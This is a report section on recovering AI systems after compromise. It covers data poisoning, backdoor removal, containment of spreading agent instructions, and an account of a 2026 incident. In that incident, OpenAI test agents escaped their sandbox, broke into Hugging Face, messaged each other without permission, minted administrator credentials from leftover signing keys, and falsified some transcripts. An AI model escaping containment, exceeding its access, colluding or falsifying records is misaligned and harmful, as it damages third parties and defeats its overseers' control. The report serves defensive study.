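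A rough measure of the harm is the number of days per year on which people rely on an altered system:

exposure = f × (D + R)

Here f is the number of successful attacks per year, D is the time it takes to notice one, and R is the time it takes to repair the damage. Suppose one company suffers a successful attack every ten years but takes 270 days to notice it and 10 to repair the damage. Its exposure is 28 days a year. Another company suffers one every year but notices within 2 days and repairs the damage in 3, so its exposure is 5 days a year. D usually matters most for attacks on integrity, because a tampered model can keep working normally for months, whereas users report an outage within minutes.

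### Stopping the spread

Responders have to shut the attacker out before they repair the system, because an attacker who still has access can steal the new passwords too. They normally cut network connections, revoke the credentials the attacker used, and copy logs and disks before they erase anything.

Containment is harder when agents can pass instructions to each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through an example with two kinds of agent. Within each kind, a contaminated agent passes a malicious instruction to fewer than one other agent on average, so the spread would die out. Messages between the two kinds raise the growth factor to 1.092 per round, so the instruction keeps spreading. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store lowers the factor to 0.381. Starting from 100 contaminated agents, the tenth round would produce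 about 241 new cases at the higher factor and almost none at the lower one. The inputs are invented, so these figures are not a forecast, but the example shows why cutting the links between groups of agents can stop an outbreak that cleaning each group separately would not.

### Recovery for each kind of change

| What the attacker changed | How to recover | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rebuild it from trusted source code or a clean image | The attacker also changed the source or the image |
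| Passwords and keys | Revoke and replace them | A key that can create new credentials stays valid |
| Stored weights | Restore a signed copy | The developer signed the copy after the tampering |
| An agent's memory or settings | Delete the entries or restore an earlier copy | The earlier copy already contains the instruction |
| Training data | Remove the poison and retrain from a clean checkpoint | Nobody can tell which checkpoint is clean |

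Companies have long experience with rebuilding software and cancelling credentials, as LiteLLM did in October. If an attacker swaps a model's weights, the owner can quickly restore the originals from a signed copy, provided it was kept somewhere the attacker could not write to.

Memory is harder to clean because the same instruction may be stored in several places. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious add-on, and that deleting an email doesn't remove the copy an agent has saved in its memory. An owner therefore has to list every place where agents store text and clean them all before reconnecting anything, because one forgotten agent can contaminate the rebuilt ones.

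Backups help only if at least one predates the compromise. If a company keeps backups for 90 days and an attacker's instruction has been in an agent's memory for six months, every backup contains it.

### Finding a clean checkpoint

A developer who discovers that a model learned from poisoned data can return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without that data. How far back to go depends on where the poisoned data entered. If a contractor tampered with the post-training data, the pretrained model is unaffected and the developer repeats only post-training. If an employee weakened a data filter on a known date, the developer can resume from any checkpoint saved before that date.

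Poison from public web pages can be anywhere in the pretraining data. Suppose it consists of 250 documents at random positions. The chance that a checkpoint has seen none of them after a share t of the training is

(1 − t)²⁵⁰

The chance that a checkpoint is clean is about 8 per cent after one hundredth of the training and about three in a million after one twentieth. Returning to a checkpoint that is certain to be clean would therefore spare the developer almost no retraining.

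The developer might settle for a checkpoint that has seen too few poisoned documents to learn the attacker's behaviour. Souly and colleagues could not plant their gibberish behaviour with 100 poisoned documents, and in this example a model would have seen that many after about 40 per cent of its training. But nobody knows the threshold for other behaviours, or whether partly learned behaviours disappear completely when training continues on clean text.

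If the developer knows the trigger, it can test saved checkpoints for the behaviour. A binary search through 1,000 checkpoints would take only about ten tests to find where the behaviour first appears. However, an early checkpoint may pass the test even though the poisoned data has already affected it. For example, the command that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model appeared far more often after post-training than before it. Post-training each candidate before testing it would be more reliable but take more compute. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, testing old checkpoints is no easier than testing the final model.

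The new training run also needs clean data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the exact version and checksum of each data source, which would let the developer repeat the run without one of them. The developer should also remove text that the compromised model wrote, since subliminal learning can pass on a behaviour through data that looks harmless.

### Removing a behaviour without knowing its trigger

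Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to repair a poisoned model directly. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training works poorly for this. For small classifiers, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) instead removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, where a backdoor may be, and then fine-tunes the rest. In some cases this stopped the attack completely and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 per cent.

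*BEEAR* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) works on language models and makes use of a regularity in their internal activity. Different triggers tend to shift that activity in a similar direction, so a defender can look for the shift instead of the trigger. The method alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find one shift δ in the activations h that makes the model misbehave on many prompts.
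2. With that shift in place, adjust the weights so that the model behaves well.

This reduced the share of triggered prompts with harmful replies from over 95 per cent to under 1 per cent for backdoors planted while training a model on human preferences. For a backdoor that produced insecure code, the share fell from 47 per cent to zero. Targeted latent adversarial training uses the same idea.

These are good results, but the defender has to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like before searching for a shift that causes it. That is possible for insecure code but much harder for a secret loyalty to an unknown party.

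The researchers could also measure their success because they had planted the triggers themselves. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. Even if the repaired model answers a million ordinary prompts well, it may still have a backdoor that none of them activated. Repair is therefore reasonable as a stopgap or for a model with few permissions. For an agent with access to important systems, it is safer to replace the model with one that has a separate history.

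### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, both with reduced safeguards. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. No human directed the attack, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

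Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They carried out the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research.

#### What the agents reached and changed

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging.

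Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the customer content the attacking agents accessed. All five appeared to contain challenges and solutions for hacking benchmarks. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The company had also verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The second finding is stronger because it rests on a check that found the software clean, not just on a lack of evidence of tampering.

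The agents created repositories on the platform with other people's credentials and used public datasets to store stolen data. They also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, which started an automated test. OpenAI reports that nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face's reassurance therefore applies to models and data that other people rely on, and doesn't mean that the agents were unable to change anything.

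#### What Hugging Face restored

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to change their access tokens. It eventually rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code across the systems that looked much like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Staff rebuilt any machine where they could not tell which of the two they had found.

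That was probably the right choice. In a comment published by SANS, one of the post-mortem's authors argues that rebuilding from known good images is better than reconstructing an attack from unreliable evidence. Rebuilding works for servers because a company can keep a clean image of each one, but a developer with a suspect model often has nothing equivalent.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to test and prepare such a model before they need it.

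#### OpenAI's own clean-up

OpenAI's internal systems had been under attack for longer. From 26 June, agents had administrator control of a server that supplied software to the test environment. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet by another route.

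On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to create a new administrator credential and regained control. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts could not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key can make new credentials. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

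The post-mortem recommends giving every agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down. With a clear rule like this, someone might have ended the test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI also had to contain the research model. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint still running. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also stopped work on models derived from the research model, a sensible precaution because that model had trained while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. Training may have reinforced this behaviour, though OpenAI's account of the timing does not prove that it did.

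#### What remained uncertain

The accounts disagree on some details. Hugging Face counted five datasets, while Red Sky Alliance's summary of the post-mortem mentions three partial ones. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Either way, the agents had little reason to alter other people's models, so the outcome is weak evidence of what a hostile state would have done with the same access.

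The evidence also has gaps. Hugging Face's timeline covers the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but a small share of the activity was missing. Agents had also made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

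Their investigation also did not cover OpenAI's repairs or the later attack on its internal systems. The conclusion that public models were unaltered rests on Hugging Face's own review, conducted with outside forensic specialists. A user can check a particular model independently by comparing its hash with that of a copy downloaded before the intrusion, or by verifying the original developer's signature.

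### Effects on other people's systems

Replacing a compromised model does not repair what it has already produced. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in 2028, when coding agents write about 95 per cent of new code at leading US technology companies. Foreign intelligence officers poison one of these agents so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The agent's developer discovers the poisoning after nine months. By then nobody can separate safe code from unsafe, and companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of work.

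The scale of the problem in the scenario is realistic. If an agent has written 2 million lines of code for one company and a person can carefully review 200 lines an hour, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. The flaws would also resemble ordinary mistakes, so reviewers could not tell which ones the attacker had caused.

Rewriting everything is probably unnecessary, however. A flaw needs fixing whoever caused it, and AI has made flaws easier to find. A company could start with the code that handles passwords, payments and access from the internet, and use a model from a different developer to help review it. If investigators recover the trigger, they can also narrow the search to projects that contained it. This requires records of which model version wrote which code. Without them, a company would have to treat all code from those nine months as suspect.

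Training data written by a compromised model is harder to recall. Suppose a developer used that data to train its next model, and customers then fine-tuned the new model for their own products. The behaviour may have weakened or disappeared, but each developer in the chain would have to check its model. The most urgent to check are models that share a base with the compromised one, because subliminal learning can pass on the behaviour even through data that seems unrelated to it. Provenance records would identify these models if each developer had recorded which models wrote its data.

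The original model's signature remains valid after the compromise is discovered, so the publisher has to issue a warning that lists the hashes of the affected files, and users have to see it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for AI developers and security agencies to share information about threats. Such a centre could distribute these warnings but could not delete copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers.

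### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to resist tampering. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning. Responding to and resolving attacks goes further than making a system robust, but the article sets no deadline for recovery and does not specify how a company should establish that a model is clean again.

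The Act was originally due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Under those dates, Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone.

Since August 2025, another part of the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice the Commission has endorsed.

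The provider of a high-risk system must document its security measures, assess the system against the Act and sign a declaration of conformity. For most of the listed uses, the provider may do the assessment itself, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. A provider that follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

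ETSI EN 304 223, which the European standards body ETSI published in December 2025, does not have that status. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. It is more specific than Article 15 about recovery, and calls for operators to adapt their recovery plans to attacks on AI and make sure they can restore a known good state.

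In the United States, NIST is writing overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. It proposed five in August 2025, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, and in early 2026 it released an outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion. Federal agencies have to use the underlying catalogue. Private companies do not have to use the overlays, but could use them to show a customer or an auditor which controls they have in place. To show that recovery works, a company would have to run an exercise in which staff restore the system from its backups and measure how long it takes.
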